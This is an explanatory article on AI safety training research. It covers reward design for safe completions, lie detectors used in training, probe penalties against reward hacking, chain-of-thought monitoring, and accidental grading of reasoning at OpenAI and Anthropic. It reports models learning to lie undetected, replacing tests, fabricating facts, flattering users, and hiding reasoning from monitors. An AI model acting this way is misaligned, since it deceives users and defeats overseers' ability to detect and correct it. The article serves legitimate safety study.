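With an ordinary penalty, a sufficiently helpful answer could outweigh a severe violation. Multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score prevents this, because a severe violation scores zero for safety and therefore zero overall. But a bare refusal with no helpfulness also scores zero, so the reward doesn't favor it over giving dangerous instructions. The method depends on the model finding a better option, such as a refusal with useful alternatives.

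When the two scores are multiplied, a gain in one can also offset a loss in the other. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy, but in the example the slightly unsafe answer scores higher than the fully safe one. The fully safe answer would score higher only if the grader gave the slightly unsafe one a safety score below 0.67.

OpenAI changed the policy along with the reward. Its earlier rule on illegal activity depended on whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new rule depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier ("meaningful facilitation"). The model may therefore describe common methods of car theft in broad terms, but it must refuse to give even general information if the user states an intention to cause harm.

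*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative route, preserving the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse while making the refusals more constructive.

### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. The test set had about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the answers.

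In the controlled experiment, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones, except for a slight drop on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Safety was 9 percentage points higher for GPT-5 than for o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

Helpfulness rose too, most on malicious prompts, where the controlled model gained more than one point on a four-point scale. However, a model can gain a full point while still refusing, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2. In the controlled experiment, the gains were small on benign and dual-use prompts, which matter more for assessing needless refusal.

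The remaining mistakes became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. This makes sense if a refusal-trained model that misjudges a request tends to answer it fully, while a model trained on safe completions still leaves out some detail.

A grader from the same company could share the reward model's errors, so Yuan and colleagues also recruited people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy.

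| Comparison | Training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The controlled result is good evidence that safe-completion training as a whole works better than refusal training. It does not show how much the severity scale contributed, because the training also rewarded helpfulness and taught a new kind of response.

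### How close the safety score comes to modeled risk

The safety score partly reflects modeled risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. To judge whether an answer would make a crime materially easier, a grader has to consider what someone could do with it, which a word filter does not. But the score measures how badly an answer violates a policy, and the policy's writers did much of the reasoning about consequences in advance. If they overlooked a kind of harm, an answer that causes it can still get the top score.

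Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI used a measure closer to modeled risk in their evaluation, but they did not train a model on it. To rate the severity of unsafe answers, a grader without access to the policy estimated how likely harm was and how bad it would be, then combined the two.

Both of OpenAI's reward models receive only the prompt and the final answer. They have no information about whether the person asking is a licensed technician or an attacker, unless the prompt reveals it. They also cannot check whether the information is on the first page of a search or whether a set of instructions works. Technical language is a poor guide to whether instructions work, because an answer full of it may be useless and one that sounds general may contain the one detail that matters. In the example above, if the grader gave the complete instructions a safety score of 0.7, they would earn the highest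 reward and training would favor them.

People also find severity hard to judge. In a study by Wu and colleagues, three annotators rated the harmfulness of 100 answers on a five-point scale. Their ratings fell within one point of each other only 61% of the time, compared with 89% for helpfulness.

Yuan and colleagues answer doubts about the grader mainly with the human review, which found the same pattern without the policy. This makes a simple grading error a less likely explanation for the results. However, the reviewers also judged harm from text, so they could have missed the same technical details as the grader.

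OpenAI addresses the problem of missing context by combining trained refusals with separate classifiers and later detection of misuse. It says its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, now make better use of context from several conversations. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. In *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the 2025 method, OpenAI says it will continue the research to help models understand difficult situations better.

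## A lie detector inside the training loop

The graders in OpenAI's refusal training receive only a request and an answer, so they may be unable to tell a convincing lie from the truth. A detector that uses the model's internal state may be able to. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what happens when developers use such a detector to decide which answers training rewards. Some models became honest and others learned to lie without triggering the detector, and the paper measures the conditions under which each happened.

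### Paired answers and two kinds of labeler

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. Researchers train it on activations from answers they have labeled true or false. It learns a weight for each number so that the weighted sum, called the score, is high for lies and low for true answers, and it flags an answer if the score passes a threshold. In the terms used so far, the lie is the hazard and the score is the signal. The score does not measure how much harm the lie would do.

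Cundy and Gleave used language models to generate about 65,000 examples. Each gives an AI assistant background information, including something it has a reason to hide, and then a question with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an entertainment app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to minors, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts it, so nobody has to guess what the model believes.

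They trained the probe on 5% of the examples, using activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and kept another 5% for testing. They used the remaining 58,500 pairs to train the model.

The experiment imitates a company with two kinds of labeler. Cheap labelers cannot recognize a lie and tend to prefer it to the truth, while expensive labelers check the facts. The detector screens every answer and sends the ones it flags to the expensive labelers. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeler with fixed rewards.

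| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 |

When the lie detector flags a true answer, the company pays for an expensive review, but the false alarm does not lower the answer's reward, because the reviewer finds that the answer is true.

A formula then turned the rewards into choices between the two answers in each pair:

$$\Pr(\text{lie preferred})=\frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

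This gives a 73% chance of preferring a missed lie to the truth and a 12% chance of preferring a flagged lie to the truth. The paper reports the second probability as 5%, which would require a reward of about −2 for a flagged lie instead of −1. The discrepancy has a modest effect on the labels. At a detection rate of 80%, they favor the lie in 24% of pairs if 12% is correct and in 19% if 5% is correct.

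### When lying pays

Suppose the detector flags each lie at random with probability $t$. The average reward for lying is

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t.$$

This equals 1, the reward for the truth, when $t$ is one third. A detector that caught more than a third of lies at random would therefore make honesty the better choice.

Random spot checks work this way. With 120,000 answers, the expensive labelers would have to check 40,000 before an honest answer earned as many points on average as a lie. A detector can make lying less rewarding with fewer reviews. In Cundy and Gleave's example, one answer in ten is a lie, and a detector trained on only 300 lies catches 80% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. The company needs 3,000 expensive labels to find the 300 lies and 15,000 more to review what the detector flags. Random checks using the same 18,000 labels would cover only 15% of the answers, and a lie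 would earn 1.55 points on average. With the detector, a lie earns −0.4. Cundy and Gleave expect developers to adopt such schemes to save money.

The calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to set off the detector. A real detector catches some kinds of lie nearly every time and others almost never. A kind of lie that it always misses earns the full 2 points, even if the detector catches 70% of lies overall.

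### Training on the model's own answers

Whether a model finds those lies depends partly on how it trains. Cundy and Gleave compared two methods, one of which is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This is on-policy training, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. If one of the eight is a lie of a kind the detector misses, the model learns to write more like it, and the next round starts with the updated model.

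Under GRPO, more than 85% of answers were deceptive once the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. That threshold is about twice the break-even rate for random detection. On 100 test questions, 93% of the trained model's answers were lies when the detector caught 57% of lies, compared with 8% when it caught 95%. The deceptive models had learned signal avoidance, since their lies very rarely set off the detector used in their training.

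GRPO needs a score for every new answer, but the labels covered only the prepared pairs. Cundy and Gleave therefore trained a second network, a reward model, to imitate the labels, and the models never interacted with the detector itself. A model could be rewarded for lying only if the reward model had learned which lies the detector missed.

A rough calculation suggests why this gets harder as detection improves. Suppose the reward model assigns probability $m$ to the detector missing a given lie. The predicted reward is $2m-(1-m)=3m-1$, which exceeds 1 only if $m$ is above two thirds. A reward model that cannot distinguish missed lies from caught ones sets $m$ to $1-t$, which again gives the break-even rate of one third. If it can distinguish them by some feature of the answer, the predicted reward for a lie with that feature exceeds 1 only if the feature is more than $2t/(1-t)$ times as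 common among missed lies as among caught ones.

| Detection rate | How many times as common the feature must be |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1 |
| 57% | 2.7 |
| 70% | 4.7 |
| 80% | 8 |
| 90% | 18 |
| 95% | 38 |

The reward model also has fewer examples to learn from when the detector misses more lies. In 58,500 pairs, a detector that catches 57% of lies misses about 25,000, while one that catches 95% misses about 2,900.

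Better reward models should therefore require better detectors, and Cundy and Gleave found signs of this. When they trained a reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy choices, the detection rate had to be above about 75% before the model became honest. For the standard reward model, the threshold in their appendix is nearer 60%, which is lower than the one in the main text. They worry that larger models will learn to recognize missed lies from fewer examples.

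They doubt that the reward model's accuracy explains everything. When detection fell from 88% to 70%, the reward model trained on exact rewards went from recognizing 35% of missed lies to recognizing 55%, while the share of lies in the trained model's answers rose from about 25% to about 90%. But a small change in predicted rewards can change behavior a lot, because training favors whichever option scores higher. The hospital cart, for example, switched routes all at once at a particular penalty.

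### Random errors compared with systematic ones

If the detector's blind spots are what matters, a monitor with random errors should work better in training than a real one of the same accuracy. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), using Qwen3-4B, a small model that learned to cheat on programming problems by replacing the tests that checked its code. They made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

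Their rewards allow a similar break-even calculation. Code earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for running, and loses 3 if it is flagged. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and errs at random, cheating earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and gets a false alarm 10% of the time, so it earns 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. By this arithmetic, honest work earns more than cheating only if the monitor is right at least 83% of the time. The artificial monitor with 70% accuracy is below that threshold but still did no worse than the real ones.

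Accuracy before training did not reliably predict which real monitor would work. Four language models judged answers equally well beforehand but gave different results in training, and the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy.

### Training on fixed answers

Cundy and Gleave's other method was to apply direct preference optimization, the technique that reduced toxic output in GPT-2, to the prepared pairs. This is off-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it did not write, so it cannot try a new kind of lie and learn that the lie works.

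Models trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, 15% of their answers to the 100 test questions were deceptive. Lying increased gradually as detection got worse, without the sudden jump seen under GRPO. Cundy and Gleave suggest that these models mostly learned how often the labels favored lies overall, rather than which lies would succeed.

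Before any of this training, the Llama model already lied in about 22% of its answers. Most of those lies were trivial or came in examples where the background information said that outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie. A rate just under 25% after training therefore means that the model did not become much more deceptive, not that it became honest.

Cundy and Gleave note that on-policy training consistently does better than training on fixed answers when the two are compared, so a developer who gives up exploration to prevent undetected lies may get a less capable model.

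### The pull toward an honest starting model

A developer can keep on-policy training and limit how far it moves the model. KL regularization does this by subtracting a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities depart from those of a frozen starting model:

$$J=R-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi$ to its probability under $\pi_0$, averaged over answers from $\pi$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull toward $\pi_0$.

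In theory, the best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their rewards. A lie that the detector misses earns 1 point more than the truth, so its odds grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model tells such a lie once for every million truthful answers. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the trained model lies about 2% of the time. With $\beta=0.05$, the factor is about 485 million and it lies 99.8% of the time.

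The measurements show a similar dependence. At a detection rate of about 70%, lying under GRPO fell toward zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the pull. With $\beta$ below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At the weakest setting, every answer followed nearly the same template, but at the default of 0.1 the answers were varied and fluent. The strength of the pull mattered much less at a detection rate of about 90%, where the reward model had seldom learned to recognize missed lies. This strength also made no significant difference to the models trained on fixed answers.

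The pull helps only if the starting model is honest. Cundy and Gleave started with a copy of Llama that they had trained to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset, and it seldom lied. They also question whether a strong pull is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models use ever lower values of $\beta$.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a narrower penalty, which applies only to changes in the probabilities the model gives to the words of the prompt and leaves it free to change its answers. On three tasks with loopholes, this kept cheating rates below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy stayed the same or improved.

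### Lowering the threshold

The deceptive models were still distinguishable from honest ones. Cundy and Gleave found that nearly all answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold could still have caught many of these lies, though it would also have raised more false alarms. It would have worked less well on the model trained on fixed answers, because most of that model's answers were truthful and also had elevated scores.

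A developer can also set a stricter threshold before training begins. For this detector, a small increase in false alarms made a large difference.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 68% |
| 1% | About 91% |
| Over 10% | Over 99% |

Moving from the first row to the second takes the detector from the range where GRPO produced models that lied to the range where it produced mostly honest ones. The added review work depends on how common lies are. If 1,000 of 100,000 answers are lies, a false alarm rate of 1% means reviewing 990 true answers to catch about 910 lies. Raising the rate to 10% means reviewing 9,900 true answers and catches about 80 more lies.

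A cheaper version of the scheme skips the review and penalizes every answer that the detector flags, true or not. Cundy and Gleave calculate that this would save 48,600 expensive labels in a typical setup. In preliminary tests, it performed similarly to the full scheme at detection rates from 50% to 90%. Above 90%, lying became more common again, and one model trained at 95% lied far more than expected. Detection rates that high bring many false alarms, and Cundy and Gleave suspect that penalties on true answers gave the reward model extra information about the detector.

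### Recommendations and the detectors available now

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a lie detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies in the relevant setting. They also advise training off-policy, strongly regularizing the model toward an honest starting model, and keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

The last of these safeguards may be weaker than it sounds, because a monitor kept out of training can still lose much of its accuracy if it shares weaknesses with the one used in training. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, one judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training against it. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in that training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

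The evidence for the 90% figure comes from a single dataset and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave also trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. A formula did the labeling. The dataset has no measure of how useful an answer is, so the experiments don't show how much honesty reduces helpfulness. The detector also had an easy task, because its training and test examples came from the same source. Cundy and Gleave expect the same factors to matter elsewhere but the exact turning point to change.

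Detectors may struggle to reach 90% in harder settings. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined a well-known probe whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%. In Cundy and Gleave's data, GRPO models switched to lying at a detection rate close to that.

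Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or deliberate underperformance in math. They checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they told the user. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest answers that it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.50.

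| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| The well-known probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier based on unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| New probe, applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the comparison favors it because the researchers kept only lies visible in the reasoning. None of these models had been trained against a detector, so the low scores did not result from models learning to avoid the signal. A developer who used one of these detectors as a penalty might start with a detection rate well below the recommended level.

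### Probe penalties that helped

Penalties based on probes have nevertheless improved behavior in several experiments. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, targeted sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Reward models often encourage it, because the people whose choices they learn from like agreement. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe on the reward model's own activations and subtracted its sycophancy score $S$ from the reward $R$:

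$$\hat R=R-\lambda S.$$

They chose $\lambda$ so that the sycophancy term typically varied three quarters as much as the original reward. A language model then wrote up to 32 responses to each request for feedback on a poem, and they kept the one with the highest combined score.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked the poem, telling it that the user disliked the poem, or giving no opinion. They calculated how often the feedback was more positive than with no stated opinion, first when the user liked the poem and then when the user disliked it. Selecting from more responses widened the gap between these two rates when the selection used the original reward, and narrowed it when the selection used the combined score.

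Choosing the best of 32 responses is a much milder test than reinforcement learning, because it can make any particular response at most 32 times as likely. The language model's weights also never changed, so the model could not learn from a response that happened to fool the probe. The result shows that the probe's score was useful for choosing among ordinary responses, but not whether it would have stayed useful in GRPO.

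In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. One set of probes found claims that were probably false, and the model, Gemma-3-12B, then had to maintain, retract or correct each one. Other probes estimated the probability that a retraction or correction had resolved the error, and that estimate became part of the reward.

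The complete system made 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Training made the model itself less prone to them, which accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore depends on continuing to run the probes after training. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce hallucinations just by making fewer claims. The same outside model labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so the labels and grades could share errors.

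Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could affect its score only through its text, not by changing its own activations. They attribute the absence of signal avoidance to this and to rewards for clear and relevant text. Freezing the detector cannot be sufficient, though, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also used the original model's activations and their models still learned to lie. The difference in rewards may matter more. Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth, while Prasad and colleagues gave no bonus for a false claim and the full reward for a genuine correction, so their model had less to gain from finding the probes' errors.

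### Changing how the penalty works

Wong and colleagues' probes read the activations of the model being trained, so the penalty could change those activations. In the coding task, models first learned to cheat in ways that the probe already missed. Later their activations also shifted, which lowered the probe's score for the same text. Most runs with ordinary probe or judge penalties still ended in cheating.

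Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, because cheating still increased the model's reward. Larger penalties suppressed more of it but strengthened the incentive for the model to change its activations. When the penalty was twice the reward for correct code and rose in proportion to the probe's score, training broke down in 40% of runs and the model gave almost no correct answers in them.

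Leaving flagged answers out of training, instead of penalizing them, prevented the shift in activations. The model could still learn to cheat from the answers that the probe missed. Easier problems helped too, since a model that can often earn the reward honestly gains less by cheating. Without any monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones.

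Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to medical questions in which patients suggested their own diagnosis and were wrong in half the cases. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. An ordinary probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. With flagged answers left out, a lower threshold and easier questions, the probe cut sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and performance fell by 1.2 points. A language-model judge achieved a similar reduction, with no loss in performance, when the threshold was lower, the questions were easier and the judge was a more capable model.

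The redesign was less reliable when the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for including more facts, which encouraged it to invent them. The improved judge fully suppressed fabrication, reducing it by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. That probe had caught 68% of the fabrications in its training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to exploit the reward.

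## When graders read a model's reasoning by accident

Many current language models, called reasoning models, write out their reasoning before answering or acting. People can read this text, called the chain of thought (CoT), directly, whereas a lie detector based on activations has to turn thousands of numbers into a score. The CoT may include a list of files to change, or a remark that a test keeps failing and could be deleted. Developers use other language models to check it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that this monitoring had been effective both during training and after release.

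The reasoning is useful because the result of a task often doesn't show misbehavior. Suppose an AI office assistant is adding up a department's expenses and cannot find the March receipts. It writes in its chain of thought that it will make up a plausible figure, then delivers a tidy spreadsheet. Someone who checks only the spreadsheet will probably miss the problem, but anyone who reads the reasoning will find it.

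The reasoning text is an incomplete record of what the model computes. Anthropic points out that words may not capture every reason for a decision, and that nothing forces the text to describe the real reasons accurately. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, therefore claims only that if a topic does not appear in the reasoning, the model is probably not working through it in many successive steps. Any work the model does without writing it down has to fit into a forward pass, the single run through the network that produces the next word or part of a word.

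In a test on mathematics, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase and the model solved problems just as well, so it was using the plain meaning of the text rather than a hidden code. Monitoring the reasoning should therefore work best against misbehavior that takes elaborate planning, and less well against deliberately mediocre work, which may need no written reasoning.

### Why developers leave the reasoning out of the reward

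If the reasoning reveals misbehavior, an obvious next step is to penalize it. The invented scores below show how that could affect the office assistant.

| What the assistant does | Score from the spreadsheet alone | Score from spreadsheet and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves March blank and explains why | 6 | 6 |
| Makes up a figure and writes that it is doing so | 8 | 2 |
| Makes up a figure without mentioning it | 8 | 8 |

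Both scoring methods are faulty because they give the top score to a made-up figure. With the first, the assistant gains nothing by leaving its plan out of its reasoning, so a monitor can find the plan and the developers can then fix the task. With the second, the assistant can get 8 points only by making up the figure and not mentioning it in its reasoning.

This is signal avoidance, and researchers call the result obfuscation, meaning that the misbehavior continues but is harder to detect. OpenAI says its earlier experiments found that penalties on reasoning can have this effect.

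OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading the chain of thought in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also avoids training against monitors that use the chain of thought, though it has selected some training examples from earlier models' transcripts using filters that could read the reasoning. Anthropic compares its outermost monitoring to the test set in machine learning, which researchers keep out of training so that it remains a valid measure.

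Under this policy, the grader has less information because it doesn't see the model's reasoning. In the example, it rewards a made-up figure that it could have caught by reading the reasoning. Developers accept this drawback to keep a monitor they can trust.

### The exposures at OpenAI

In the same statement, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. An automated system it had built to detect graded reasoning found some in training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI had already released all these models. GPT-5.5 was not affected.

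Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, received an early draft of OpenAI's analysis and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, the graders were language models that read a transcript of each attempt at a task and scored it, and the score influenced the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts, though that figure may cover only one part of the training.

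Nobody had set out to grade the reasoning, so its effect depended on whether it changed the grader's opinion. A grader might lower an answer's score after reading that the model had guessed, or raise it because the reasoning sounded confident.

### The exposures at Anthropic

Anthropic had disclosed a similar error a month earlier. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computed the reward had access to the chain of thought. The error was confined to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. It had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

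In some of these episodes, the reasoning reached preference models, which score responses by predicting how much people would like them. The tone or content of the reasoning could change a preference model's score, but it would not affect code that only compares a final number with the correct answer. The share of episodes in which a grader received the reasoning can therefore be larger than the share in which the reasoning affected the reward.

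Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error in training Opus 4.6. It affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but mostly near the end of training, which may have more influence on the finished model. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed to graders, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid the practice.

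In August 2026, Anthropic published new estimates in a risk report covering events up to mid-July. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic Risk Report* and describes them as lower bounds. The right-hand column below gives the chance, calculated from those estimates, that a random sample of 100 episodes would contain at least one with exposed reasoning.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance of finding one in 100 |
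|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview is below the 8% that Anthropic gave in April, possibly because the August figures count only episodes later used in training. Otherwise, the problem looks larger in the new report, which adds Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the list. Anthropic also admits that it found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to a news item on Webull, a trading platform, the company's new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

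### How the companies could have found the errors sooner

Redwood Research suggests a simple audit in which someone looks for reasoning in 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes expose reasoning to the reward code, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 1 in 4,000. The person checking has to know that reasoning should not be there, which may have been part of the difficulty at Anthropic.

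Redwood Research also thinks a few hours should have been enough to notice the problem when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The August estimate makes that look optimistic for Opus 4.6. If only 0.2% of episodes were exposed, a sample of 100 would probably have missed the error, and an auditor would have needed about 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding it. Checking a few episodes from every kind of task would have been more efficient, since the error was concentrated in three kinds.

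Software can do the same job on a larger scale. Redwood Research also proposes a test in which a program changes only the chain of thought in a finished episode and recomputes the reward. If the reward changes, the reasoning has influenced it. Language-model graders can score the same transcript slightly differently each time, so the program has to look for differences larger than this variation. Redwood Research estimates that a process able to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

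### Two checks on OpenAI's models

After finding the exposures, OpenAI checked whether they had done any damage, starting with the graders. If seeing the reasoning had strongly influenced the graders, their scores should have differed from those of graders that hadn't seen it. Redwood Research reports that graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access that had slightly different instructions.

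OpenAI's second check concerned the monitorability of the trained models. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's behavior from what the observer can see, which here is mainly the chain of thought. OpenAI had recently introduced a set of tests that produce a monitorability score, essentially by comparing a monitor's judgment of what a model did with what the model actually did. A high score means the reasoning gives the monitor the information it needs.

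Suppose a model cheats on some tasks and not on others, and a monitor reads its reasoning on all of them. A simplified score multiplies the monitor's detection rate by the share of honest attempts it correctly leaves unflagged. With a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. If training made the model stop mentioning its cheating, the detection rate would fall, and so would the score.

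OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. The company also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do a rerun for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A rerun is the better test because, in a single run, a gain from something else could offset a loss from the exposure and keep the score level.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agrees. The two checks are good evidence against a large effect, which was a reasonable concern beforehand.

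### A penalty too rare to notice

A smaller effect is harder to rule out. Redwood Research considers a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions wanting power for itself in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the model's score only when it does. Over time, the model might learn to omit such remarks without changing the rest of its reasoning, so the monitorability score could stay the same.

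In a million training episodes, the affected grader would score 15,000, and 15 of those would contain the remark. (Redwood Research gives the product of 1.5% and 0.1% as 1.5 in 10,000, but it is 1.5 in 100,000.) If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree in 3% of episodes because of small differences in their instructions, which Redwood Research considers plausible, they would disagree in about 450 of the 15,000 episodes. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 20, so another 15 disagreements would not stand out.

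The 15 penalties could still affect training more than the 450 disagreements, because all 15 discourage the same remark. If the disagreements are unrelated to any particular kind of reasoning, their effects mostly cancel out. Similarly, Wong and colleagues' artificial monitors, whose errors were random, did less harm in training than their accuracy would suggest.

Fifteen penalties in a million episodes might be too few to teach the model anything. The pressure would also weaken as the model learned to make the penalized remark less often, because it would then receive fewer penalties. The danger depends on how much training there was, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret.

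Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed the grader's decision in 1% of the episodes it scored, which the measurements don't rule out, the changed decisions would cover 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood Research thinks this could be more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly monitorability deteriorates has used, and on a more capable model. In the example of the rare remark, the corrected figure is 150 million tokens, a tenth as many, so the comparison with those studies is weaker.

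These comparisons assume that the effects of training add up across episodes. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as everything else combined, a million episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 100 episodes in which the reasoning alone determined the reward. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but says the teams training the largest models probably know much more about it.

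OpenAI also tested how much graded reasoning it takes to change certain properties of the chain of thought, such as how confident it sounds. In all but one of these experiments, graders read the reasoning in more samples than they had for any released model, and the properties did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties tested. It would like OpenAI to run similar experiments on rare remarks about a model's own goals, which might respond to training at a different speed.

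### What the remaining doubt is worth

Redwood Research estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The 80% refers to the concern added by the exposure, not to the chance that the models are safe. If news of the exposure had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 1% to 2%, the evidence would bring it down to 1.2%.

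It separately puts the chance that the exposure taught the models to suppress remarks about seeking power, or similar worrying thoughts, at roughly 3%. Even if that happened, monitors might still catch a dangerous action, because a model that needs to plan in writing cannot easily leave the plan out. But it can leave out a passing remark about its motives and work just as well, so the developers would mainly lose an early warning that something was wrong with the model. They might then release it or use its output to train the next one.

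The estimate also depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The company told Redwood Research that the rare-remark example was unlikely but could not share its reasons. OpenAI staff may have read enough transcripts to know that the model never wrote such remarks. Redwood Research considers the analysis reasonable if readers give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but unconvincing if they suspect it of publishing only favorable results.

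A direct measurement of the pressure on the reasoning is missing and would help both kinds of reader. Redwood Research suggests averaging the scores of graders that can see the reasoning, and separately of graders that can't, over several versions of their instructions, then dividing the difference between the two averages by the usual spread of rewards in training. Agreement between graders gives only a loose upper limit on the pressure.

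### Mythos Preview and secret tasks

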